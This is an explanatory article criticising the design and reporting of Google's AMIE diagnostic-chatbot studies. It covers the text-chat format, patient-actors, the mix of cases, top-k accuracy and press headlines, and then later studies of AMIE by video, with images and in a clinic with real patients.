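# Criticisms of the AMIE studies and of the claim that AMIE outperforms physicians

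## What the first AMIE study did, what it found and how it was reported

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research chatbot that Google built to hold medical consultations. It asks patients about their symptoms and medical history, proposes diagnoses and suggests what to do next. Google's researchers introduced the first version in January 2024. It communicated through typed messages and ran on PaLM 2, a large language model that Google had released in 2023. The researchers reported that AMIE had outscored primary care physicians (PCPs) on nearly every measure in a simulated examination.

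The study first appeared in 2024 as a preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues), before peer review. Nature published an enlarged version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues), in April 2025. Vivek Natarajan and Alan Karthikesalingam jointly supervised the work and are listed last in both versions, where biomedical papers usually put the senior authors. Natarajan also contributed to the design, technical implementation and evaluation framework, and he and Karthikesalingam signed Google's public announcement. All the authors were employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study.

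Critics have since objected to the study's use of text chat, its use of actors and selected cases instead of patients, and the way judges scored the consultations. How much each objection matters depends on the details of the study.

### The examination

The researchers built AMIE by further training PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts from a collection of 98,919 recorded conversations at American clinic visits. They then had copies of AMIE simulate consultations. One copy played a patient with a given condition, another played the doctor, and a third determined when the conversation had ended. A fourth, which was given the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance so that the doctor could try again with the same patient. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions. The critic assessed empathy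 and professionalism as well as diagnostic questions, so AMIE's training in typed chat covered several of the qualities on which judges later scored it.

The researchers modelled their test on the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which is commonly used to assess medical students and doctors. In an ordinary OSCE, the candidate moves through a series of stations, often eight to twelve. At each one, a trained actor plays a patient from a written case, the candidate has a fixed time to take a history or reach a diagnosis, and an examiner marks the performance against set criteria.

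Tu and colleagues moved this online. They recruited 20 board-certified PCPs, ten in Canada and ten in India, with a median of seven years in practice after residency. Twenty patient-actors, also ten in each country, played scenarios written in India, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each scenario had a correct diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. For every scenario, the actor consulted both AMIE and a PCP, in random order and without being told which was which. Both consultations took place by live text chat, which the physicians were not used to using with patients, and the actor had to finish within 20 minutes. Both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human.

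One scenario that the researchers published in full shows how this worked. The patient, "Patricia Wilson", is 45 and had about 20 minutes of chest pain two hours ago. The correct diagnosis is angina (pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) or one type of heart attack, and the acceptable alternatives are gallbladder disease and indigestion. The physician asked what made the pain better or worse and learned that walking made it worse and rest relieved it, which is typical of angina. AMIE did not ask about that, but it did ask about the quality of the pain, earlier illnesses, smoking and family history of heart disease, and the actor told it about gallstones diagnosed five years before. The physician had also asked about medical conditions, but the actor never mentioned the gallstones.

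AMIE ended its consultation by giving reasons to suspect a heart problem, listing the tests the patient would probably need and urging her to seek an in-person evaluation at once. The physician wrote that the problem needed escalation but told her to go to the emergency room "should your pain recur", which was the riskier advice given the correct diagnosis.

After each consultation, AMIE or the physician completed a form with three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, a judgement on whether the patient needed a video or in-person visit, and recommendations for tests, treatment and follow-up. The actor then scored the conversation on 26 criteria, such as politeness and listening. Specialist physicians from the relevant field read the transcripts and forms, with no indication of which were AMIE's. They had the answer key and scored 32 criteria, from history-taking to the suitability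 of the treatment. The researchers drew many of these criteria from existing tools, including the patient questionnaire of the UK's General Medical Council and the practical examination of the Royal College of Physicians.

### How the researchers measured diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The researchers scored these lists by top-k accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k entries. Top-3 accuracy, for example, counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis is among its first three entries.

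In the Wilson case, for example, the physician's list was, in order, acute coronary syndrome, acid reflux, biliary colic (gallstone pain), pulmonary embolism and pancreatitis. AMIE listed ten conditions, with unstable angina first and gallbladder disease eighth. The answer key named a heart attack. Acute coronary syndrome includes both heart attacks and unstable angina, and the scoring rule accepted diagnoses closely related to the correct one as well as exact matches, so both lists should count as correct at k = 1. If gallstones had caused the pain, the physician's list would be correct only from k = 3 onwards, and AMIE's only from k = 8.

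AMIE always listed ten diagnoses, while the physicians listed 5.36 on average in the Nature version, so comparing top-k accuracy at high values of k favours AMIE almost automatically. The top-1 and top-3 figures do not have this problem, because every list had to include at least three conditions.

### Results

AMIE's top-k accuracy was significantly higher than the physicians' for every k from 1 to 10, in both the preprint and the Nature paper. In the Nature paper, the P values for matches with the correct diagnosis were 0.0017 at k = 1 and 0.0002 at k = 3, so chance would very rarely produce gaps that large. P values don't measure the size of a gap, however, and Tu and colleagues gave no top-1 or top-3 percentages in the text. They plotted the accuracies as curves and, in the abstract, reported only "greater diagnostic accuracy".

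| | Preprint, January 2024 | Nature paper, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| PCPs | 20 | 20 |
| Specialists scoring each scenario | 1 | 3 |
| Specialist axes on which AMIE scored higher | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Patient-actor axes on which AMIE scored higher | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

The Nature paper extends the 2024 experiment with ten more scenarios and more raters, so it should not count as an independent replication.

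In both versions, the specialist axes on which AMIE did not win included whether the recommendation about escalating to a video or in-person visit was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of confabulation (invented facts). In the preprint, AMIE also had no significant lead in avoiding inappropriate treatments or in recommending suitable follow-up. These are mostly questions of safety. Tu and colleagues described AMIE as "non-inferior" on the axes it did not win, which is too strong. To show non-inferiority, researchers normally decide in advance how large a shortfall they would tolerate and then test against that margin. The papers instead describe tests for a difference, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test would provide.

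The diagnostic advantage was also uneven. When Tu and colleagues divided the 159 scenarios by specialty, AMIE's lead in top-k accuracy was significant at every k only in respiratory medicine and internal medicine, which together supplied 48 scenarios. In neurology it was significant only for k above 5. It was not significant in cardiology, gastroenterology, or the combined group of obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. These groups are small and the researchers did not design the study to compare them, so the non-significant results do not show that AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate in those specialties. But "more accurate than PCPs" describes an average over a particular mix of cases, and much of the advantage came from respiratory and internal medicine.

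The researchers also had AMIE write differential diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. An auto-evaluator, a second language model used in place of the specialist raters, rated these lists about as accurate as the ones AMIE wrote after its own consultations, and rated both sets more accurate than the physicians' lists. The physicians had apparently collected the information that a good diagnosis required, and AMIE made better use of it. The specialists still scored AMIE higher on every history-taking axis, but whatever they were rewarding there did not produce more useful information for the diagnosis.

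### From the abstract to the headline

Both abstracts report "superior performance" by AMIE on most axes, then say the research should be interpreted with caution because physicians do not normally consult by live text chat. Anyone who read either abstract in full would therefore have seen the main reservation. Both then call the results a "milestone". The introductions go further and warn against treating the study as representative of usual practice, including telemedicine.

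Some of the preprint's wording was nevertheless looser than the study design justified. In the introduction, Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with "expert clinicians". One of Nature's referees objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that the study had tested AMIE only against practising generalists, and the authors adopted the referee's phrase. The same referee asked them to define top-k accuracy, and the Nature paper includes a worked definition that the preprint lacked. The preprint had been public for about 15 months when the Nature paper appeared.

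Google's announcement was in one respect more restrained than the papers. In the main text of *AMIE*, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) wrote that AMIE performed simulated diagnostic conversations "at least as well as PCPs", although two picture captions contained the stronger verb "outperformed". In the limitations section, they wrote that their method probably underestimates the real-world value of human conversation. They ended the post by describing AMIE as early experimental work and "not a product".

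The post also gives a top-10 accuracy of 59.1% for AMIE and 33.6% for unassisted clinicians, which a hurried reader could mistake for results from the consultations. These figures come from a different experiment, in which an earlier version of AMIE and 20 generalist clinicians worked on 303 difficult case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine, without interviewing any patients or actors.

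Nature's news section covered the preprint the same month, long before the journal published the study. The headline of Lenharo (2024), *Google AI has better bedside manner than human doctors*, continued "and makes better diagnoses". The first half reflects the preprint's scores for empathy and communication, and the second reflects its top-k accuracy. The headline omitted the conditions under which the researchers obtained those results. The patients were actors, the conversations were typed rather than held in person, and the "human doctors" were 20 generalists. A reader who saw only the headline would come away with a claim about medical practice that the researchers had not made and had warned against.

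The body of the story was more careful. Karthikesalingam told Lenharo that the result "in no way means" that a language model is better than doctors at taking a clinical history. That is a striking thing for a senior author to say about a study in which specialists had scored the model higher on every history-taking axis. It is defensible all the same, both because the physicians were working in an unfamiliar medium and because AMIE's own diagnoses were no better for having taken the history itself. Adam Rodman, an internist at Harvard Medical School who had no part in the study, thought the tool might be useful but should not replace conversations with physicians, since medicine depends on human relationships as well as on collecting information. Rodman's point would stand even if every score in the preprint were right. (Rodman later helped to lead a hospital study of AMIE with Google's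 researchers.)

The authors were partly responsible for Nature's headline. They did not write it, and they stated their reservations in the abstract, in the announcement and in interviews, which is more than many authors do. But they chose the words "superior", "outperformed" and "milestone", and they reported the tally of 28 axes out of 32. That tally gives politeness the same weight as a missed emergency. Most of the axes concern communication, where AMIE's long and well-organised replies may have helped it, as the authors acknowledged. An abstract that gave the top-1 accuracies and put "in simulated text consultations" in the same sentence as "superior" would have been harder to shorten into a claim about doctors in general.

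Some later coverage gave more context. When a newer AMIE study appeared in Nature in 2026, the technology news site The Next Web opened its report by saying that two AI systems, one of them AMIE, had matched doctors and in some areas outperformed them. It said in the next sentence that none of the patients were real.

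## Text chat and the physicians' unfamiliarity with it

Language models ordinarily communicate by live typed chat, but doctors rarely do. Remote consultations are mostly by telephone or video. Physicians can hear a patient's breathing and tone of voice, and on video they can watch the patient's face or ask to see which movement hurts. When they write to patients, it is usually about matters such as repeat prescriptions or test results, and nobody expects an answer within seconds. Critics of the first AMIE study therefore object that its scores partly reflect how well each side copes with typing.

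Tu and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They wrote that the lack of voice and visible expression "may have been an unfair disadvantage to the clinicians", and that physicians with proper training in the medium might have performed differently. Before the study, the PCPs had two pilot sessions on the chat interface but no formal training, and the researchers did not design the sessions to improve their performance.

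AMIE was trained on thousands of simulated chats, which averaged 21 turns. The *Peer Review File* reports that the physicians' consultations in the study averaged about 20. The recorded clinic visits in AMIE's training data averaged 150. The test conversations were therefore about as long as the simulated chats and far shorter than an ordinary spoken visit.

The 20-minute limit probably also held the physicians back more than AMIE, because they had to type every sentence while AMIE could produce a paragraph at once. The researchers delayed AMIE's replies to help disguise it, which would have narrowed the gap in speed but not in the length of replies.

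The actors wrote no more to AMIE than to the physicians, and the conversations had no more turns, but AMIE's longer messages may have raised its empathy scores. Tu and colleagues reasoned that a long, orderly reply looks as though someone spent time on it, and that patients tend to be more satisfied when doctors spend more time with them. They did not test this idea, for example by cutting AMIE's messages to the length of the physicians'. It is plausible, because a doctor on the telephone can show concern by tone or by waiting for an answer, but in chat has to type it out. Some of AMIE's extra words may also have been useful explanation, in which case the higher ratings were partly deserved.

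Peter Szolovits, an MIT computer scientist who refereed the paper for Nature, suspected that, except in "very limited circumstances", typed turns would not be a natural way for patients to communicate with either a human expert or an AI. Remote consultations typically include speech, and video lets a patient show a skin lesion or a stiff joint. The authors called this an excellent point. They replied that they had used text because it allowed a randomized, blinded design and "is what is most natural for LLMs like AMIE".

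The argument from blinding is good, since the actors would have known at once from a synthetic voice which consultation was AMIE's. The other reason comes close to restating the objection. Tu and colleagues put it better in the paper itself, where they argue that chat is a realistic way to test a language model because most people already use language models that way. That is true, but it makes the test realistic only for AMIE, not for the physicians. Tu and colleagues had also advised the organisations that supplied the cases to favour ones for which a text consultation would be reasonable, which should have kept out cases that nobody could handle without seeing the patient.

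### The transcript swap

AMIE diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the physicians' consultations as from its own, which helps to show how much the chat hurt the physicians. If typing had stopped them from asking the right questions, their transcripts should have lacked facts needed for a good diagnosis, and AMIE should have done worse with them. The researchers also cut the conversations off at various points and found that both AMIE and the physicians had usually obtained enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns, with neither noticeably faster than the other.

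This is decent evidence that chat did not impair the physicians' information-gathering, at least for diagnosis. Its weakness is its reliance on the auto-evaluator. AMIE's lists had a significant lead over the physicians' own at every k when specialists scored them, but only from k = 4 upwards when the auto-evaluator did. The auto-evaluator could therefore also have missed a modest difference between the two sets of transcripts.

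The swap also doesn't show whether the physicians would have reasoned better if they had heard the patient speak and had not been typing under time pressure, because it tests only what a good reader could extract from the conversations they had by text.

The swap also doesn't measure empathy. A physician can collect every relevant fact through curt questions, and AMIE would diagnose just as well from the transcript even if the actor felt interrogated. The swap therefore supports the claim about diagnosis, but the objection still applies to the communication scores, which make up most of the tally.

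### Adding pictures to the chat

Google's next response was to let patients send images and documents. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in 2026) tested a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later Google model that can interpret images. The researchers compared AMIE with 19 PCPs on 105 scenarios, each of which included a skin photograph, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or a clinical document such as a laboratory report. The actor could upload the item if the doctor or AMIE asked for it. The researchers chose ambiguous images and wrote the histories so that neither the image nor the conversation would be enough on its own.

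AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate overall than the physicians', and specialists preferred it on 29 of 32 general axes and on 7 of 9 new axes for handling images and documents. Its diagnostic lead was again uneven. The lead was statistically significant for clinical documents but not for ECGs or skin photographs when each was analyzed separately, perhaps because each group was small. The physicians' accuracy fell more than AMIE's when specialists judged an image to be of poor quality.

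The study answers one part of Szolovits's complaint, since a patient could now show a rash. The rest still applies, because the physicians were still typing and could not hear or see the patient. The pictures were stored files, so the physicians could not ask the actor to lift an arm and watch the movement. Saab and colleagues acknowledged that real-time video is more common in telemedicine than this kind of messaging.

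### Letting the physicians speak

The best evidence on the medium comes from *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026). It describes a version of AMIE, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that could talk with a patient and watch them over a video call. One part of the system speaks. Two others work in the background so that the conversation doesn't stall, one planning what to ask and the other keeping a record of what the system has seen and heard.

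Before the main study, the researchers ran a pilot that was close to a direct test of the objection. Actors played each of 20 scenarios six times, once with AMIE and once with a PCP by text, by audio and by video. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each consultation against a 20-point checklist written for that scenario. The table gives mean scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

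| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking, PCPs | 57.5% (49.2–67.5) | 77.5% (66.7–87.5) | 72.5% (58.3–85.0) |
| History-taking, AMIE | 78.3% (71.7–85.8) | 78.3% (68.3–87.5) | 81.7% (70.8–90.8) |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, PCPs | 75.0% (61.2–87.5) | 80.0% (68.8–90.0) | 76.2% (61.3–90.0) |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, AMIE | 92.5% (86.2–97.5) | 90.0% (81.2–97.5) | 97.5% (93.8–100) |
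| Treatment and management, PCPs | 53.8% (40.0–67.5) | 63.7% (50.0–75.0) | 67.5% (53.8–81.2) |
| Treatment and management, AMIE | 61.3% (51.2–71.2) | 61.3% (47.5–73.8) | 62.5% (52.5–72.5) |
| Communication, PCPs | 72.5% (62.5–85.0) | 70.0% (60.0–80.1) | 72.5% (52.5–90.0) |
| Communication, AMIE | 95.0% (87.5–100) | 95.0% (87.5–100) | 90.0% (82.5–97.5) |

Typing lowered the physicians' history-taking scores considerably but barely changed AMIE's. The physicians trailed AMIE by 20.8 points in text, 0.8 in audio and 9.2 in video. On these figures, text chat accounts for more than half of the 20.8-point gap. The physicians' treatment scores were also lower than AMIE's in text and slightly higher when they could speak, but the intervals are too wide to conclude much from this difference.

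The pilot had only 20 scenarios, and different PCPs handled the text, audio and video sessions for each one so that nobody could reuse what they had learned. Chance differences between physicians could therefore account for some of the pattern. The pilot was also the physicians' practice run on the interface, so they may have been at their most awkward with chat, whereas the PCPs in the first AMIE study had already had two sessions. Still, the text and audio intervals for the physicians' history-taking barely overlap, and the change is in the direction that critics had predicted.

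The physicians scored no better on communication when they could use their voices, but this is weak evidence against the critics. The scores are a poor measure of whether a patient would have found the physician warmer on the telephone. The scoring model worked from written transcripts and the forms completed afterwards, so a reassuring tone could not earn points. The checklist also defines communication narrowly. In the example that Nagda and colleagues published, a case of gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), the communication points are for explaining the likely cause clearly and for giving reassurance and home-care instructions.

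### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The transcript swap suggested that physicians gathered information well enough in chat, but the pilot suggested that chat made their history-taking much worse. Both can be true because the swap tested whether a conversation contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, while the pilot scored doctors on how many checklist topics they covered. In the gastritis case, the six history points include questions about painkillers, warning signs such as weight loss, and ulcers in the family. A doctor could skip several of these and still recognise gastritis.

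The physicians' diagnostic scores in the pilot fit this explanation. They stayed between 75% and 80% in all three media, even though the history-taking score was 20 points lower in text than in audio. When typing, the physicians seem to have skipped questions that belong in a thorough history but were not needed for the diagnosis.

Those questions can still matter, because a doctor who never asks about painkillers may diagnose gastritis correctly but fail to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. In the first AMIE study, chat most likely did little to create AMIE's lead in diagnosis but inflated its lead on the history-taking axes. This is an inference across different physicians, cases and versions of AMIE, and nobody has repeated the swap with spoken consultations.

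### The main video study

For the main study, Nagda and colleagues used 100 new scenarios and three arms: AMIE by video, AMIE by text and PCPs by video. Only ten of the 30 PCPs mentioned in the abstract held consultations, while the other 20 judged the recordings. The ten were American, had an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency, and came from a pool that the researchers had screened partly for experience in telemedicine or urgent care.

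The judges still preferred AMIE. It scored 83% on the case checklists, and the physicians scored 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77% (p = 0.039), but the difference in top-3 accuracy, 98% to 90%, was not significant. AMIE also scored higher on history-taking, 86% to 78%. Consultations lasted about nine minutes for both, so extra time does not explain AMIE's higher scores.

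AMIE by text did nearly as well on diagnosis, with 90% of its first diagnoses correct. That was 13 points higher than physicians by video, though the researchers reported no significance test for this comparison. It is the comparison closest to the choice a patient might face, between a chatbot and a video appointment. The result makes it hard to argue that AMIE's diagnostic lead is an artefact of making doctors type, at least for the 2026 version.

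The actors' ratings changed much more. In the first study, which used text chat, they rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 axes. Nagda and colleagues used the same axes in a study where the physicians could speak, and AMIE by video was significantly ahead only on assessing the patient's condition and explaining it. Its average was still higher on 19 of the 26. The model, physicians and actors also differed between the studies, and Nagda and colleagues used fewer scenarios, which makes significant differences harder to find.

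AMIE by text scored well below the physicians by video on personal connection. Actors gave AMIE 66% for building rapport and the physicians 82%, and for showing interest in them as a person, 57% against 77%. Szolovits's doubt about patients also gained some support from actors who had used both versions of AMIE. They found video easier than text (88% against 71%) and more effective for communicating their concerns (89% against 79%). In interviews, some preferred text for privacy, such as when discussing mental health. One recalled "frustrating wait times between messages" when texting human doctors in the pilot, while AMIE answered quickly. That frustration could easily have affected the actor's ratings of the doctors, regardless of the quality of their medicine.

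The video comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. The researchers asked them to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face, so the actors spoke to a blank screen. Nagda and colleagues acknowledged that this may have hurt the physicians' rapport and empathy scores. There was no arm in which physicians typed, so the pilot's most interesting result still rests on 20 scenarios and an automated scorer. Moving from text to speech also prevented full blinding, as the first study's researchers would have expected, because AMIE's synthetic voice was recognisable.

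Another kind of unfamiliarity may have affected the physicians in the main study. The widest gaps were in observation and examination. On guiding patients through a physical examination, for example, AMIE scored 72% and the physicians 39%. Nagda and colleagues thought the physicians might be following the habits of in-person practice, where they examine patients themselves and have little reason to coach them. The developers had focused on making AMIE more proactive about examinations and more complete in its histories, using simulated cases with similar checklists, so AMIE was again more specifically prepared for the test than the physicians were.

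Nagda and colleagues wrote that the earlier text-based studies "may underestimate physician performance" because physicians are more used to telephone and video. Those studies include the first AMIE study, the one with images, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), which compared AMIE with 21 PCPs over 100 multi-visit scenarios. Two of the first study's lead authors, Anil Palepu and Mike Schaekermann, also led the video study, so this part of the criticism is no longer really in dispute.

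### A second unfamiliar task

The physicians' task was even more unusual in a 2025 study from the same list, *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI*, by Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues. They tested guardrailed AMIE, a version that takes a patient's history by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. The system writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a PCP later reviews the write-up and decides what to tell the patient. The researchers compared it on 60 scenarios with two groups working under the same restriction, one of PCPs and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Guardrailed AMIE outperformed both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan.

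The restriction makes sense for an AI system, because giving a diagnosis or treatment plan is a regulated activity reserved for licensed professionals, but it was artificial for the human groups. A PCP normally explains and advises during the conversation, and here had to withhold advice and prepare the case for another doctor to decide. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are more used to working under a physician's supervision, but they too ordinarily advise their patients. Both groups also had to type. Guardrailed AMIE was built for this job, and Vedadi and colleagues conceded that their design probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Their result helps in judging whether AMIE could prepare cases for a supervising doctor, but it is a weaker comparison with clinicians at their normal work than the first study, where the PCPs were free to give advice.

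## Actors instead of patients, and the choice of cases

All the comparisons so far, including the one by video, used actors. An actor works from a prepared case and knows which facts belong to it. Real patients forget when a symptom began or leave out what embarrasses them, and they may be in pain or frightened, so a good score with actors may not carry over to a clinic.

Tu and colleagues conceded much of this in the supplement to the Nature paper. They wrote that the actors may have described their symptoms with "greater structure, depth or clinical detail" than doctors can usually expect, and may have understood the medical context better than patients do.

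The physicians interviewed the same actors, so clear answers helped them too. The objection weakens the comparison only if vague or rambling answers would have hurt AMIE's performance more than the physicians'. That is plausible, because AMIE was trained on simulated patients that answered from a written case, much as actors do, while the physicians had years of experience with real patients. But AMIE's training also included transcripts of real clinic visits, so it had some exposure to untidy conversation.

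The actors also rated the consultations. In the *Peer Review File*, an anonymous referee doubted that actors could stand in for patients in judging what matters to a patient. The authors agreed that being ill might change how someone experiences a consultation, but thought this affected ratings of the patient's state of mind, such as feeling at ease, more than ratings of the doctor's behaviour, such as politeness. The distinction is sensible, but the claim that AMIE has a better bedside manner depends on the ratings of the patient's state of mind, which are less reliable.

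### Seven simulated personalities

The same referee asked about patients who struggle to read or write messages, or whose answers don't follow medical logic. In reply, the researchers used their dialogue simulator to replay the study's scenarios without human participants. AMIE interviewed seven kinds of simulated patient: normal, angry and rude, chatty, sensitive, worrier, exaggerator and "poor English". Its diagnostic accuracy varied little across the first six and fell most for the patients with poor English, who had trouble giving it precise and relevant information.

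Tu and colleagues at first reported this only in their letter to the referee, where they described AMIE's performance as robust with "minor variations". The referee would accept the paper only if it included the result, because of the result's importance for health equity. Tu and colleagues report it in the Nature version and concede that AMIE has "significant difficulty" when a patient's English is poor.

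No physicians interviewed the simulated patients, so the experiment can't show whether a PCP would have lost as much accuracy. A language model also played the confused and angry patients, and it may have made them more coherent than real ones. The drop in accuracy with poor English still matters, because the people who most need cheap medical advice will often include those who write English badly.

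### Nearly every patient had a disease

The centres in Canada and India that ran the examination chose the conditions. Google's researchers sent them a review of the conditions most common in primary care and suggested covering the main body systems and, within each, diagnoses that appear in general medicine curricula. Leaving the choice to the centres kept the developers from tuning AMIE to the test, which is a strength of the study. The scenarios left out psychiatry, paediatrics, intensive care and hospital inpatients, and the researchers did not design them to test cases with several illnesses at once.

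The scenarios were based on a medical curriculum, which is mostly a list of diseases, and 146 of the 149 in the preprint had a disease as the correct answer. The exceptions included a woman seeking advice about an uncomplicated pregnancy and a patient with symptoms caused by too much caffeine.

The anonymous referee called this the study's "greatest limitation". In primary care, the referee wrote, "well over 80%" of the work of assessing new symptoms is ruling disease out. The referee gave no source for the figure, but Tu and colleagues accepted the point and wrote in the paper that most of this work is ruling disease out. The referee worried that people would use such a system at home, as they use ChatGPT. A chatbot that has only been asked which disease someone has could lead healthy people to believe they are seriously ill and to get tests they don't need.

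An example with invented figures shows why the mix of cases matters so much. Suppose a system flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients, first with the share of disease in the Nature paper's 159 scenarios and then with a share of 20%, a loose reading of the referee's estimate.

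| | 92% have a disease | 20% have a disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a disease | 920 | 200 |
| Patients correctly flagged | 828 | 180 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 828 of 844 (98%) | 180 of 340 (53%) |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns, but in the second almost half of the people it flags are healthy. A physician with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise just as many false alarms, so the arithmetic alone does not favour the physicians. But AMIE and the physicians had very few chances in the study to show restraint. Generalists practise it every day, and if they are better at it than AMIE, these scenarios would mostly not have shown the difference.

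Top-k accuracy also hides overdiagnosis, because a list would count as correct at k = 3 even if "resolved constipation" came third, behind two diseases the patient did not have. The specialists could penalise an unnecessary referral under the question about escalation, one of the few where AMIE had no significant lead.

### The ten added cases

In reply to the referee, the researchers commissioned ten more scenarios, two each in cardiology, gastroenterology, internal medicine, neurology and respiratory medicine. Nine involved no new disease, and the tenth was a recurrence of chest pain from acid reflux. Actors, physicians and specialists followed the same procedure as before. The additions lowered the share of scenarios with a disease from 98% to 92%.

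AMIE's lists again looked more accurate than the physicians', but the differences were not statistically significant, and ten cases were too few to make significance likely. A simple sign test would reach significance only if AMIE and the physicians got different results on at least six of the ten cases and the same side did better in all or nearly all of those. Ten cases are also too few to show that AMIE seldom raises false alarms. Even if it made no mistakes on nine disease-free patients, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would extend to about a third.

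Tu and colleagues said that the extra cases increased their confidence in AMIE's ability to tell whether disease was present, but that the set was too small for firm conclusions. Given that limitation, their added confidence deserves little weight. The referee had also wanted the mix of specialties to match what generalists see. The authors replied that this would need a much larger study, and that no examination of this type could represent real primary care. That is a fair defence of the design, but it rules out treating the accuracy figures as estimates of how AMIE would perform in a GP surgery.

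The choice of cases raises a different problem in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 study of multi-visit care. The researchers designed its 100 scenarios to reflect British clinical guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and BMJ Best Practice. AMIE could search hundreds of pages of clinical guidance while planning treatment, and it scored higher than the physicians on keeping to guidelines. Searching guidance is useful, but it helps most in cases written around guidelines.

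### Ordinary people describing a case

An Oxford-led study gives some idea of what happens when the user is not a trained actor. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They wrote scenarios for ten medical conditions and gave them directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. They then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to work through the scenarios either with one of the models or with any other method they chose, usually a search engine.

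According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, about 56% of the time. Volunteers using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. Volunteers without chatbots were better at identifying the condition, with more than 40% correct.

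The volunteers tended to give information a little at a time and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Their wording also affected the advice they received. In a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, one volunteer told GPT-4o about suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", and it advised immediate medical attention. When another reported a "terrible headache", it suggested migraine and rest in a dark room.

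These models were state of the art in late 2024 but are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The comparison with AMIE is also loose because general chatbots mostly respond to whatever the user types, whereas the developers trained AMIE to ask for missing information. A good question about how the headache started could have helped the second volunteer. The volunteers weren't ill either. But the study measured what people concluded after the conversation, while AMIE's top-k accuracy measures only whether the correct diagnosis was on AMIE's list. A correct diagnosis may not help a patient who doesn't believe or understand it.

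### A clinic with real patients

The first published test of AMIE with real patients took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) described it in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and The Lancet published the study in October. Alphabet funded the study, and Rodman, who had commented on the first AMIE study for Nature in 2024, helped lead it.

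Each patient had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic about a single complaint. Up to five days before the visit, the patient chatted by text with AMIE, which took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary. This version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that, with no further medical training for either model.

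The study had a single arm, so every participant used AMIE and there was no control group. Accounts of the study give different numbers of patients because some dropped out. Of the 114 who began the session with AMIE, 100 finished it and 98 were included in the analysis. The other two missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts and the law did not allow a video visit there.

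A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of clinical harm or a request from the patient. No supervisor stopped a chat. The preprint mentions three times when a supervisor added or corrected something, including a statement by AMIE that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covered the Lancet version, reported that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

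It is encouraging that none of the 100 chats was stopped, but that could still happen if the true rate of stops were 3 or 4%. The clinic's staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and none of the participants turned out to need it. The study therefore could not test whether AMIE recognises a real emergency, which is probably the most important thing for such a system to get right.

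Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), in the top three in 73, and first in 55 (56%). AMIE's diagnostic accuracy therefore did not collapse with real patients, which is the study's most useful evidence on the objection to actors.

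The 90% may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, however. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis often rested on the clinician's judgement, and most of the clinicians who answered the survey had read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced them, AMIE was partly marked against its own suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, which is consistent with such influence, though the difference was not significant. Simple complaints that need no test may also be easier to diagnose.

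Independent physicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the clinicians without being told which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or for the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

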